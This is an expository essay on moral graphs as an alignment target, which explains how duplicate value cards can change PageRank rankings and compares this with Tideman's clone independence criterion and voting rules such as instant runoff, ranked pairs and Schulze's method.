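# Duplicate values, clone independence and agenda power in moral graphs

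## How a moral graph is built and ranked

A moral graph is a directed graph used to rank values. Each node is a value, written as a short description of what people attend to when they make a choice. An edge from one value to another means that people judged the second wiser in a particular context. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed the moral graph as an alignment target, which it defines as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training an AI model. Members of the public supply the values and the judgments, and an algorithm selects the winning values.

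Which value wins can depend on wording, even when participants' judgments stay the same. Suppose two participants consider how a chatbot should advise the parent of a child who refuses to do homework. One description is titled "Igniting Curiosity" and the other "Following the Child's Interests", but on a close reading both participants would watch for the same things in the child. Other participants judge this shared value wiser than four others, and judge a rival, "Fostering a Healthy Family Environment", wiser than three. If the graph has one node for the shared value, that node wins with four incoming edges to the rival's three. If it instead has a node for each description, and two of the four edges happen to go to each, the rival wins.

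### Interviews and values cards

Klingefjord and colleagues call their procedure Moral Graph Elicitation. It starts from scenarios, which in their study were messages a user might send to a chatbot. Participants picked one of three: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used at the US Capitol. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what an assistant like ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

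People tend to answer that question with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot is instructed to look for the value behind it. It can ask what the person attends to in similar choices, what good thing a rule exists to protect, when the person last lived by the value, or whom they admire for living by it. The goal is a list of attentional policies, the criteria a person pays attention to when choosing. The list excludes merely instrumental criteria, a restriction that comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend wants a place that is open and allows some intimacy, but only the intimacy counts towards a value, because the person wants to honour it for its own sake. A value is then defined as a set of non-instrumental attentional policies that people often use together in a shared kind of choice.

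A language model writes the result as a values card, with a title, a short summary and the list of policies. On one real card, "Igniting Curiosity", the summary is that ChatGPT should spark genuine curiosity in the user and help the user do the same for others. The card's policies include moments when the user's eyes light up with interest and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied. 97% of participants ended up with a card.

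The model writes the text of each card, though, and can leave out something the participant said. One participant opened the abortion interview by calling abortion murder and, after a long exchange, received a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would mean encouraging people in false religions, and eventually accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The card printed by Klingefjord and colleagues does not include this restriction.

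Software compares each new card with the canonical cards already in the pool, each of which stands for all the cards that express one value. The software adds a new node to the graph only if it finds no match.

### Stories and edges

A set of cards doesn't show a developer which ones should prevail. Klingefjord and colleagues reject both voting on the cards and averaging them. They argue that values depend on context. A single person in a city and the head of a family of twelve in a small town may need different values, and an average loses the information about which value works where. They also argue that people's values improve as they meet new situations and notice what they had missed. Averaging cuts off that learning and settles for "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

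Participants compare pairs of values and judge which is wiser, not which they prefer. By the paper's definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once they learn to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This may be because A clarifies what was really important about B (Taylor's idea) or adequately balances B against other important values (an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang). These judgments don't require an ultimate moral theory, only that people recognise each local step as learning.

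Most people would struggle to apply that definition to two cards alone, so GPT-4 writes them a story. The model first groups cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it then works out what both values are really about, what the second clarified about the first, and how each attentional policy changed. In the story that leads from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", the narrator used to push through routines and ended up exhausted, until a casual conversation about astronomy led to hours of research that took no discipline. The participant reads the story alongside both cards and gives a wisdom judgment by answering yes, no or not sure to whether the narrator became wiser. Each participant saw three stories.

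If a majority agrees that the second value is wiser, the graph gains an edge pointing to it. Each edge is labeled with a context, a short phrase that a language model derives from the scenario, such as "When motivation is an issue". The judgment applies only in that context. Many pairs produce no edge. For example, participants agreed that neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment was better, because moving from one to the other means deciding that something else matters. The paper calls this a shift in focus rather than a gain in wisdom.

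There is some doubt about the exact rule. The Meaning Alignment Institute, where the three authors work, published a report on the same trial in October 2023. That report, *OpenAI x DFT*, describes four possible answers, one of which is that the two values are unrelated or parallel concerns. It also describes a rule that requires more than a majority, since the team discarded an edge if a substantial minority thought the gain ran the other way or if the answers scattered too widely.

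In either version, people still vote, but on comparisons between values rather than on the values themselves, so the familiar problems of voting theory may well still apply. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that the extra information in a moral graph can help avoid some of these problems, but they leave the argument for later work.

The stories seem to be a weaker part of the method than the voting. GPT-4 writes each one to make the transition plausible, so a "yes" mixes approval of the value with approval of the story. The authors acknowledge this and do not know how far a convincing story can sway a participant.

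### From edges to scores

To turn edges into a ranking, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, which Larry Page and three colleagues at Stanford devised to rank web pages by the links between them. In its standard form, the score of a value $v$ is

$$PR(v) = a \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{\text{outdegree}(u)} + b(v)$$

The sum runs over every node $u$ that has an edge to $v$, meaning every value that people judged less wise than $v$. $PR(u)$ is the score of $u$, and $\text{outdegree}(u)$ is the number of edges leaving $u$, so a value with two wiser successors directs half of its score towards each. The constant $a$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that score that is passed on. The baseline weight $b(v)$ is the amount $v$ receives regardless of its incoming edges, and it is usually the same for every node. Because each score depends on other scores, a computer starts from a guess and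 reapplies the formula until the scores barely change.

The 2024 paper doesn't include this formula or a value for $a$. It also doesn't specify whether an edge backed by a large majority weighs more than one that barely passed. In the standard form, both count the same.

Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank because it lets judgments build on each other along a path. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. With $a = 0.85$, a common setting elsewhere, and a baseline weight of 1, B scores 1, A scores 1.85, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85, or about 2.57. Counting only direct judgments would tie A and D at one each. Klingefjord and colleagues compare PageRank to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, rather than asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate. This method depends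 on wisdom judgments being transitive, meaning that people who accept the steps from B to A and from A to D would also accept D over B. They think this holds for at least one step and call for more research on longer chains.

Calculating the scores for the homework case gives the same result. If each of the seven lesser values has a single outgoing edge, the curiosity value scores 1 + 4 × 0.85 = 4.4 as one node, and the family value scores 3.55. If the curiosity value is split into two nodes, each scores 2.7 and ranks below the family value. Nobody in the example compared curiosity with family life, and participants in the real trial declined to put either first, but PageRank still orders them because it gives every node a score.

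### The 2024 trial

Klingefjord and colleagues used the survey platform Prolific to recruit 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values after deduplication and 100 edges. It had one small cycle, a loop in which following the edges leads back to the starting value, and the researchers ignored its edges when they aggregated the graph. They expect cycles where a question is really about who wins and who loses. Their procedure cannot resolve these cycles, so they suggest using separate personalised models or another method, such as a vote.

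In the earlier report from the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71 candidate edges had enough votes to consider, and the team dropped 2 of them because participants disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper does not explain why these figures differ from its own count of 100.

Either way, the graph is sparse. A hundred edges among 85 values average just over one incoming edge per value. Five hundred people who judge three stories each produce at most 1,500 judgments, or about 15 per edge, and fewer if some went to pairs that did not become edges. Picking winners separately for each context further reduces the evidence behind each one. In a graph this sparse, moving an edge or two from one node to another could easily change the result.

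Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had a fair position after seeing it next to one value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. This is decent evidence that people accept the local steps, but much weaker evidence about the ranking as a whole, since someone looking at three cards cannot tell how a duplicate elsewhere in the graph has changed the scores.

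The case for PageRank over a plain tally rests mostly on the result for one value. Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether experts' values would rise in the ranking without anyone naming the experts beforehand. For the abortion scenario, they counted women who had had or considered an abortion as experts, and used a prompt to find the interviews in which participants mentioned this. The prompt found 60 interviews, covering 20 distinct values. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, appearing in 22% of the interviews, or about 13. As the researchers added edges from more participants, "Informed Autonomy" climbed to the top of the PageRank ordering but slipped slightly under direct votes.

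That result is encouraging, but it covers one value in one scenario, and nobody independently established that this value was the wiser one. The choice of test value also depended on deduplication, because which value counts as most common among 60 interviews depends on which cards the software had merged. A stricter or looser merge might have led to a different "expert" value to follow.

### Training, and what came after

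Klingefjord and colleagues sketch two ways to use the ranking to train a model. In the first, developers generate several replies to a user's message, identify the moral context, and look up the highest-ranking value for that context. Human annotators or a language model then rate each reply by how well it follows the attentional policies on that value's card, and the ratings feed a standard method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The lookup repeats at every turn because the context may change, for example when a user who began by asking for advice becomes distressed. Only the top value matters in this method, so a duplicate that changes which value ranks first changes what the model learns. In the second, developers write replies for all the values that apply in a context, order them by their values' positions in the graph, and train a reward model (the component that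 scores replies during training) on that order. A duplicate could then also do harm further down the ranking. The paper does not report a trial of either method.

Its authors wrote in 2024 that they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph. In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute had planned to use 100 scenarios instead of three, with participants from around the world, and estimated that gathering participants and running the models would cost $50,000. That graph does not seem to have appeared. *Research Applications*, the institute's undated list of projects, includes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress, so the plan had apparently shifted from people to generated data. (A proposal on the same list for a moral graph about San Francisco housing policy had no funding.) In *Wise AI*, a page for a small grant, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset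 and an academic paper from synthetic data within four to six months. The final report on that grant contains no results.

In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on synthetic conversations. The institute first used a chain of prompts to work out what deserved attention in each user's situation. The model keeps the attentional policies, but its documentation doesn't mention a moral graph, and it has no accompanying paper.

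None of the posts that the Meaning Alignment Institute lists up to February 2026 announces a larger graph in its title or summary. The latest, *Model Integrity and Character*, is about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. In it, Klingefjord argues for a structured way to express, compare and update a model's values, but doesn't mention moral graphs.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025), a paper about aligning AI systems and institutions together, describes the 2024 study again but reports no new graph. It treats model training as a step outside Moral Graph Elicitation. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine moral graphs guiding AI agents that act as democratic representatives and negotiate faster than any poll could be run. They leave open whether the method scales to larger and more diverse populations, and what formal properties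 anyone can guarantee for a democratic mechanism that aggregates values.

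## Tideman's clone independence criterion

In the homework example, a value lost because two nodes divided its support. Elections have the same problem. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He did a quick calculation and nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. Michelle would have won 23 to 13 if all of Charlotte's voters had voted for her.

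*Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger example. In 1934 Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary for governor of Oregon to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923, although the two Republicans together took about 61% of the three candidates' votes.

Tideman turned the complaint into a precise test for voting rules that use rankings. The test defines clones and limits how the result may change when one of them is removed from the ballot.

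### The definition

Two or more options, but not all of those on the ballot, form a set of clones if no voter ranks any other option between two of them or tied with one of them. Voters may prefer one clone to another, and they may disagree about which is better. For example, a and a′ are clones if some voters rank a > a′ > b and the rest rank b > a′ > a, but not if even one voter ranks a > b > a′.

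This definition refers only to ballots, not to what the options are like. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, explain why it is still a reasonable stand-in for similarity. Suppose voters place the options in a space of attributes and prefer those closer to their own position. If every voter sees two options at the same point, no voter will rank a third between them. The reverse inference is weaker, as Zavist and Tideman acknowledge, because two quite different options can be adjacent on every ballot if no voter happens to have preferences that would separate them. With a single voter, any two neighbors on the ballot are clones, as long as a third option is running. Whether two values are clones therefore depends on how people rank them, and the answer can differ from what a comparison of the text on their values cards would show.

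Now the requirement. Let $A$ be the options on the ballot, $V(A)$ the winner or tied winners that a rule selects from them, $C$ a set of clones, and $x$ any member of $C$. A rule is independent of clones if, for every set of ballots, two conditions hold. For every option $y$ outside $C$,

$$y \in V(A) \iff y \in V(A \setminus \{x\})$$

and for the clone set as a whole,

$$C \cap V(A) \neq \emptyset \iff (C \setminus \{x\}) \cap V(A \setminus \{x\}) \neq \emptyset$$

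Removing a clone must not change whether any given outsider wins or whether at least one clone wins. Both conditions are "if and only if" statements, so they also cover adding a clone. If a rule always produces exactly one winner, the second condition follows from the first, because a clone wins whenever no outsider does. If ties are possible, both conditions are needed. Neither condition restricts which clone wins.

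### Why it is weaker than Arrow's condition

Clone independence resembles a better-known condition from the economist Kenneth Arrow, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the collective order of two options depend only on how voters order those two. In single-winner elections, people usually take it to mean that removing any losing option must not change the winner.

Hardly any rule always keeps the same winner when a losing option drops out. Take three voters with the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Suppose a rule elects a. If b drops out, c beats a by two votes to one, so any rule that follows the majority when only two options remain must switch to c. By symmetry, the same problem arises if the rule elects b or c.

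Clone independence permits that switch. No two of these options are clones, because for each pair, at least one ballot ranks the third option between them. Zavist and Tideman describe their criterion as a weakened form of consistency across agendas, where an agenda is the set of options on the ballot. Cycles like this one prevent practical voting rules from being fully consistent, but some of those rules meet the weaker criterion and others don't.

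The criterion protects the result only against exact clones. If nearly everyone ranks a new option next to an old one, but a few people don't, adding the new option can still change the winner, even under a rule that satisfies the criterion.

### Opposite ways of failing

Under plurality voting, each voter's top option gets one vote. Suppose 100 voters prefer a to b by 62 to 38. Then a near-copy of a enters, and the ballots become:

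| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 28 | a > a′ > b |
| 34 | a′ > a > b |
| 38 | b > a > a′ |

Every voter ranks a and a′ next to each other, so they are clones. But b now wins with 38 votes, against 34 for a′ and 28 for a. This is vote splitting, and it rewards people who nominate copies of their rivals, as Tideman did at school. Ballots in a real plurality election record only first choices, so the Oregon totals alone can't show whether Zimmerman and Dunne were clones or merely had overlapping support.

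The Borda count fails in the opposite direction, because adding a clone can help the original option win. An option earns one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose 60 voters prefer a to b and 40 prefer b to a, so a wins by 60 points to 40. Now suppose b′ is added directly below b on every ballot. The 60 voters rank a > b > b′, which gives a two points each and b one. The 40 voters rank b > b′ > a, which gives b two points each and a none. b now wins by 140 points to 120, although no voter has changed their mind about a and b.

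Option b gains a point from its copy b′ on all 100 ballots, while a gains one on only 60. With $k$ copies ranked below b, a scores $60(k+1)$ and b scores $100k + 40$, so b's lead grows with each copy. Even if 90 voters prefer a and only 10 prefer b, nine copies are enough for b to win by 910 points to 900. Under Borda, each side therefore gains by adding inferior versions of its own option to the ballot.

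Clones can also change which of the other options wins. Copeland's rule scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses. Suppose c beats a, a beats b, and b and c tie. Then c wins with a score of 1, against 0 for a and −1 for b. If two clones of b are added, a beats all three versions of b and c ties with them. Now a has three wins and one loss, so it wins with a score of 2, while c still has 1. The condition on outside options rules this out, since no version of b wins in either case but adding clones changes the winner from c to a. This also matters for moral graphs, because a value can gain extra incoming edges when a value ranked below it has duplicates.

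Tideman examined 13 existing rules and found only two that were independent of clones. One of them, GOCHA, declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top. The other was the alternative vote, now more often called instant runoff. (Approval voting, in which voters approve as many options as they like, came close. It is safe when voters treat the copies as identical and approve all or none of them, but it can fail when they approve only their favorite copy.)

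### Instant runoff

Instant runoff starts by counting first-place votes, as plurality does. If no option has a majority, the method eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of its ballots to the highest-ranked remaining option on that ballot. This repeats until one option has a majority.

On the 100 ballots above, the first round gives b 38, a′ 34 and a 28. None has a majority, so a drops out. Its 28 voters all rank a′ second, so a′ beats b by 62 to 38, the same margin by which a beat b when a ran alone.

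Tideman argues that this always works. When a clone is eliminated, each of its ballots passes to another clone if any remain, because no outsider is ranked between them. The set of clones therefore keeps its votes until only one member is left. That member then has the same votes, against the same remaining rivals, as it would have had if the other clones had never run.

In 2014, Freeman, Brill and Conitzer studied rules that score options by their positions on the ballots and eliminate options round by round. They proved that instant runoff is the only such rule to satisfy an independence-of-clones property. A runoff version of Borda, for example, also eliminates options in rounds but lacks this property.

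The example also shows a flaw in instant runoff, which eliminates a first even though a beats both other options head to head. It beats b by 62 to 38. It beats a′ by 66 to 34, because all 38 of b's supporters prefer a to a′. An option that beats every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and many theorists think a rule should always elect it. Tideman considers the failure to do so a serious shortcoming of instant runoff. He also considers it a serious shortcoming that a voter can cause an option to lose by ranking it higher. He wanted a rule that had neither defect and was still independent of clones.

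### Ranked pairs

Rules based on head-to-head margins are natural candidates for clone independence. Clones have identical margins against every outsider, since each voter ranks the whole set either above or below that outsider. Adding a clone therefore adds only its margins against the other clones. But those margins can be enough to violate clone independence, as Tideman showed with the minimax rule, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

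In Tideman's example, 27 voters choose among four options, of which w, x and y are clones. Each clone beats the fourth option, z, by 3 votes. Among themselves the clones form a cycle in which x beats y by 13, w beats x by 9, and y beats w by 5. Although z loses to every other option, it wins because its worst defeat is by only 3 votes, while each clone has a defeat of at least 5. If w leaves, the cycle disappears and x wins undefeated. Tideman concluded that a clone-independent rule must ignore the size of the defeats in a cycle among clones when choosing between the clones and the other options.

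Ranked pairs, the rule he devised, builds a full ranking from the most decisive comparisons down:

1. List all head-to-head contests in order of their margins, largest first.
2. Accept each result in turn as a constraint on the final ranking, unless it contradicts results already accepted. In that case, skip it.
3. When only one ranking fits, the option at the top wins.

On the 27 ballots, the rule accepts x over y and then w over x. The next result, y over w, would close the cycle, so the rule skips it. It then accepts all three clones over z. The ranking is w, x, y, z, so w wins. The winner is still a clone if any one of the three is removed. Removing w makes x the winner, removing x makes y the winner, and removing y leaves w as the winner.

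This works because a clone's contests with outsiders repeat ones already on the list, with the same result and margin. Suppose a ranking puts one or more outsiders between two clones. The outsider among them with the largest margin for or against the clones has that same margin against both, so the ranking matches the majority for one clone and contradicts it for the other. Moving the second clone next to the first removes the largest violation and can introduce only smaller ones, so the rule can't select a ranking that separates the clones. Their place among the outsiders depends on margins they all share, and contests between clones determine only the order within the set.

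Tideman could prove that ranked pairs was independent of clones only when no head-to-head contest was tied and no two contests had the same margin, apart from contests that differ only by swapping clones. He suspected that the result held generally, had looked for a counterexample without finding one, and invited others to look.

Two years later Zavist and Tideman found an example, with seven options and nine voters, in which the original rule violates the criterion. Ten of the contests have the same margin, 3. The rule allows ties in the list to be broken in any order and counts every option that wins under some order as a winner. The clones are b and b′. One way of breaking the ties treats b and b′ differently and produces the ranking a, b, c, d, e, b′, f. Three outsiders stand between the clones, although all nine voters put them side by side, and an outsider, a, wins. Without b′, a doesn't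 win under any order. So the presence of a clone affected whether an outsider was among the winners, which the criterion forbids.

Zavist and Tideman repaired the rule by picking one voter and using that person's ballot to break all ties. A random draw settles any ties on the ballot itself. The rule sorts tied contests by the higher-placed option on this ballot, then by the lower-placed one. When the two options in a contest tie with each other, the ballot decides which counts as the winner. Like every other voter, this one ranks the clones together, so the tie-breaking can no longer separate them. Zavist and Tideman proved that the repaired rule is independent of clones in every case.

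This is a technicality in an election with a million ballots. It matters more when there are few votes, as on each edge of the 2024 moral graph, because equal margins are then common.

### Schulze's method

Markus Schulze proposed another repair of minimax in 1997. The current text of *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) lists more than 200 organizations that use his method, with over four million members in total. The Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the early adopters.

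The method treats each head-to-head result as a link with a strength, such as its margin. A path from a to b is a chain of these links, and its strength is that of its weakest link. For every pair, the method finds the strongest path in each direction. If the strongest path from a to b is stronger than the strongest path back, a ranks above b. Schulze proves that these comparisons never form a cycle, so at least one option is always ranked below no other.

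In Tideman's example, the strongest path from w to x is the direct link, with a strength of 9. The path back from x to w goes through y, and its weakest link has a strength of 5, so w ranks above x. It also ranks above y, by 9 to 5, and above z, which has no winning link to any other option, so w wins again.

Extra clones can't change the comparison between two outsiders, because they create no stronger paths between them. Suppose a path goes from an outsider to clone a, passes through other clones, and leaves from clone a′ to a second outsider. The first outsider's link to a′ is exactly as strong as its link to a, so the path could go straight to a′ and skip the links in between. Dropping links never makes the weakest one weaker, so the shorter path is at least as strong. Similar reasoning covers paths that start or end at a clone.

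These refinements over minimax may gain little in practice. Tideman judged that minimax fails only in very unlikely configurations of cycles, and thought that most electorates might reasonably prefer it for its simplicity. Schulze cites simulations in which his method and minimax agreed almost 99% of the time. But neither point is very reassuring if somebody adds clones on purpose, or if a procedure generates them in bulk.

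### Which clone wins

Clone independence guarantees that the right clone set wins, but the winner within that set can still be a poor choice. This may be tolerable for politicians with the same platform, but it is less tolerable for values, because the wording of the winning card guides the model's training. "Igniting Curiosity" and "Following the Child's Interests" could be clones on every ballot and still lead a model to behave differently.

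In 1996 Laffond, Lainé and Laslier proposed a stricter condition, composition consistency, that also covers this choice. Divide the options into clone sets, with every remaining option in a group of its own. Run the rule once with each group standing as a single option, then run the same rule again among the members of the winning group alone. A rule is composition-consistent if this two-stage count always gives the same result as a single count of all the options:

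$$V(A) = \bigcup_{C \in V(\mathcal{K})} V(C)$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the division into groups, and $V(\mathcal{K})$ is the group or groups that win the first stage. Composition consistency implies clone independence because the result of the first stage doesn't depend on how many members each group has.

Instant runoff fails it on the 100 ballots above. The group containing a and a′ beats b, and a beats a′ by 66 to 34, so the two-stage result is a. Instant runoff elected a′ because it compared the clones only by first places, so the 38 voters who put b first had no say in the choice between a and a′. If the candidates were values, participants who favored a different value would have no influence on the wording of the winning one, even if nearly all of them agreed which version was wiser.

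Schulze's method in its basic form also fails, in a subtler way. Suppose 100 voters choose among the clones a and a′ and two outsiders, d and e:

| Voters | Ranking of the groups |
|---|---|
| 40 | clones > d > e |
| 30 | d > e > clones |
| 30 | e > clones > d |

The clones beat d by 70 to 30, d beats e by 70 to 30, and e beats the clones by 60 to 40. The defeat of the clones by e is the weakest link in this cycle, so the clones win as a group. If 55 of the 100 voters prefer a to a′, a beats a′ directly by a margin of 10. But a also has a stronger path to a′ through d and e, whose weakest link has a margin of 20, and a′ has an equally strong path back to a through d and e. The method therefore declares a and a′ tied and the majority for a has no effect, although a would have won among the clones alone.

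Ranked pairs handles this case correctly. It accepts the clones over d and d over e, skips e over the clones, and later accepts a over a′. In general, ranked pairs is composition-consistent if the same voter's ballot breaks ties at both stages. Zavist and Tideman's 1989 proof already gave reason to expect this, because it splits a winning ranking of all the options into a winning ranking of the clones alone and a winning ranking of everything else with one clone as a stand-in. Tideman's original version is not composition-consistent, since its handling of ties violates even clone independence.

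Schulze lists composition consistency among his method's properties. This seems to contradict the example, but his extended version breaks ties like the one between a and a′ by using randomly drawn ballots and discarding weak links. He shows that one clone then ranks above another with the same probability as in a contest among the clones alone, so a is certain to win in the example. The choice of version therefore matters to anyone who adopts the method for its treatment of clones.

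Another general fix is to search the ballots for clones, hold a contest within each clone set, and then apply any voting rule to the remaining candidates. Tideman considered a method like this and rejected it as incoherent, because the result can change abruptly when a tiny change in the ballots creates or removes a clone set.

The Borda example shows how bad the jump can be. When b and b′ are recognized as clones, b′ drops out and a beats b by 60 to 40. If one of the 40 voters with b > b′ > a moves a up one place, to b > a > b′, the clone set no longer exists and all three options go into the Borda count. As a result, b beats a by 140 to 121, and a loses because one voter ranked it higher.

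Deduplication in a moral graph works similarly, except that software compares the texts of cards instead of looking for patterns in ballots. It has the same jump, since two cards either merge or don't. It also settles the wording without a vote, because the canonical card replaces its duplicates.

### Whether anyone can see it

Voters and candidates may not believe that a rule is independent of clones, even when it is. Berker and colleagues point out that a candidate who doesn't trust the proof may still withdraw for fear of splitting the vote. A candidate who does trust it may also withdraw, expecting angry supporters to blame a defeat on vote splitting. Such withdrawals reduce the benefit of clone independence.

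Berker and colleagues therefore ask which rules are *obviously* independent of clones. The idea comes from auction theory, where the economist Shengwu Li distinguished auctions in which honest bidding is the best strategy from those in which people can also see that it is. This is easier to see in an auction with a rising price, where a bidder only has to decide whether to stay in, than in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which takes some hypothetical reasoning about what others might do. For elections, Berker and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every step of the count but can do only a small, fixed amount of calculation. A rule is obviously independent of clones if its count can run in rounds that let such an observer confirm that clones make no difference.

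By this definition, instant runoff and ranked pairs are obviously independent of clones, and Schulze's method is not. This fits intuition fairly well, since anyone can watch a clone's ballots pass to its twin in instant runoff, while finding the strongest paths in Schulze's method takes a calculation over the whole table of results. But a method whose clone independence is easy to check can still choose badly among the clones. On the 100 ballots above, instant runoff picked the version that 66 voters thought worse.

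## How duplicates change a PageRank ranking

Tideman's definition of clones requires complete ballots, which a moral graph doesn't have. The 85 values in the 2024 trial form 3,570 possible pairs, and each participant judged three of those pairs. No participant ranked all the values, so nobody can check whether every participant would have ranked two of them next to each other.

The idea still carries over if the results of comparisons stand in for individual rankings. Two values are clones in a moral graph if every judgment against a third value comes out the same for both. In terms of edges, $v$ and $v'$ are clones if, for every other value $x$,

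$$x \to v \iff x \to v' \quad \text{and} \quad v \to x \iff v' \to x$$

There can be an edge between $v$ and $v'$, just as Tideman lets voters prefer one clone to another. The condition is looser than Tideman's because it uses only the overall result of each comparison. If every participant treats two values alike, the results must match, but they can also match when individual participants treat the values differently. Since each edge belongs to a context, two cards can be clones in one context but not in another.

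The edges in a sparse graph are partial evidence of how people would judge. A missing edge may mean that participants rejected a step, or that nobody asked them about it. Two unrelated values can therefore look like clones because nobody has compared either of them with anything. Sparse data can also make two wordings of the same value look different, because participants happened to see stories about one and not the other.

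With this definition, Tideman's two conditions, one for outsiders and one for the clone set, apply to PageRank as they do to a voting rule.

### Four versions of one graph

The graph below is invented and has the same shape as the homework example. Four values point to A, three others point to B, and the graph has no other edges. Every node has a baseline weight of 1, and $a$ is 0.85. The other versions of the graph add duplicates but leave everyone's opinion of the original values unchanged.

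| Version of the graph | Best score for A or a copy of A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A, one B | 4.40 | 3.55 | A |
| Two copies of A, all four values point to both | 2.70 | 3.55 | B |
| The same, plus an edge from one copy of A to the other | 4.995 | 3.55 | A |
| One A, plus two duplicates of a value below B | 4.40 | 5.25 | B |

The scores in the first row are those of the homework example, where each lower value passes on 0.85.

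### Splitting the leading value

In the second version, the four values that pointed to A point to both of its copies, because anyone who judged A wiser would also judge a duplicate wiser. But each of the four now splits its 0.85 between two edges, so each copy scores 1 + 4 × 0.425 = 2.70 and B wins.

The homework example, where two of the four edges went to each copy, gave the same score. It therefore doesn't matter here whether PageRank splits the support because participants compared each lower value with both copies, or the support is already split because they compared each lower value with only one. If the edges are split three to one, the copy with three edges scores 3.55 and ties with B. A keeps its lead only if one copy receives all four edges, since the other copy then has no edges and doesn't affect the ranking.

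The result also holds for any $a$ above 0. If $n$ values point to A and $m$ point to B, then $k$ copies that share A's support equally each score $1 + an/k$, while B scores $1 + am$. B wins whenever $n/k$ is less than $m$. With two copies, A needs more than twice as many edges as B to stay ahead.

Duplicating A can also lower the scores of values that have nothing to do with B. Suppose one of the four lower values also points to a value X. Before the duplication, this lower value sends 0.425 to A and 0.425 to X. Afterwards it has three outgoing edges and sends about 0.283 along each, so X loses about 0.14 although nobody has compared X with either copy of A. X could then drop below a value it used to beat.

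### An edge between the copies

The third version adds an edge from one copy of A to the other, meaning that people judged one wording slightly wiser. Such an edge is likely if deduplication misses the copies, because two wordings of nearly the same value are obvious candidates for one of GPT-4's stories.

The less favored copy still scores 2.70. It has only one outgoing edge, so it passes 85% of that score, or 2.295, to the favored copy, which ends up with 2.70 + 2.295 = 4.995. That is more than A had when it stood alone. Two effects account for the difference of 0.595:

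- Half of the support from the four lower values now reaches the favored copy by way of the other one. This extra step shrinks it by a further 15%, which costs 0.255.
- The other copy adds 85% of its own baseline weight, a gain of 0.85. Nobody had to judge A wiser than any additional value to produce it.

More generally, suppose $n$ lower values point to both copies and have no other edges. The favored copy then scores more than the single value did whenever $n$ is below $2/(1-a)$, which is about 13 when $a$ is 0.85. The 2024 graph is so sparse that few of its values can have had that many incoming edges. So if participants compare a value with a slightly worse version of it, the worse version will usually raise the better one's score. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) cites a 2004 proof by Chien and colleagues that adding an edge always helps the node it points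 to, in both score and rank.

The third version doesn't itself violate clone independence, because A won before and a copy of A wins now. But duplicates can also make a losing value win. If we add one lesser version of B to the original graph, with an edge to B, the three values that pointed to B now point to both versions. B's score rises from 3.55 to about 4.21, still too low to beat A. With two lesser versions, each pointing to B, B's score is 4.995 and it wins.

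Edges in both directions would distort the ranking far more. People could accept a story in which someone moves from the first wording to the second, and also one in which someone moves back. If both edges entered the graph, the two copies of A would pass their scores back and forth and each would reach 18. The 2024 trial was partly protected against this because the pairs that the Meaning Alignment Institute dropped as contentious had edges both ways.

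### Duplicates lower in the graph

In the fourth version, A and B each have a single node, but C, one of the three values below B, has two duplicates. Each copy of C has its own baseline weight of 1 and its own edge to B, so B has five incoming edges and scores 1 + 5 × 0.85 = 5.25. A still scores 4.40 and loses. With only one duplicate of C, A and B would have tied.

This violates the first condition of clone independence, because adding clones of C changes the winner from A to B, neither of which is a clone of C. Copeland's rule failed in a similar way when clones of one losing option gave another option extra victories.

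The extra score also passes to values further up the graph. If B had one outgoing edge, to a value D, each duplicate of C would add 0.85 to B and 0.85² ≈ 0.72 to D. In a longer chain above C, each duplicate would raise every value, by a smaller amount at each step. But a duplicate raises only the values it leads to. If C had pointed to both A and B, each duplicate would have added 0.425 to both and left the gap between them unchanged.

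PageRank with equal baseline weights is not clone independent. It lowers the score of a value whose support is spread over several nodes, as plurality voting does, and raises the score of a value that sits above several versions of another value, somewhat like the Borda count.

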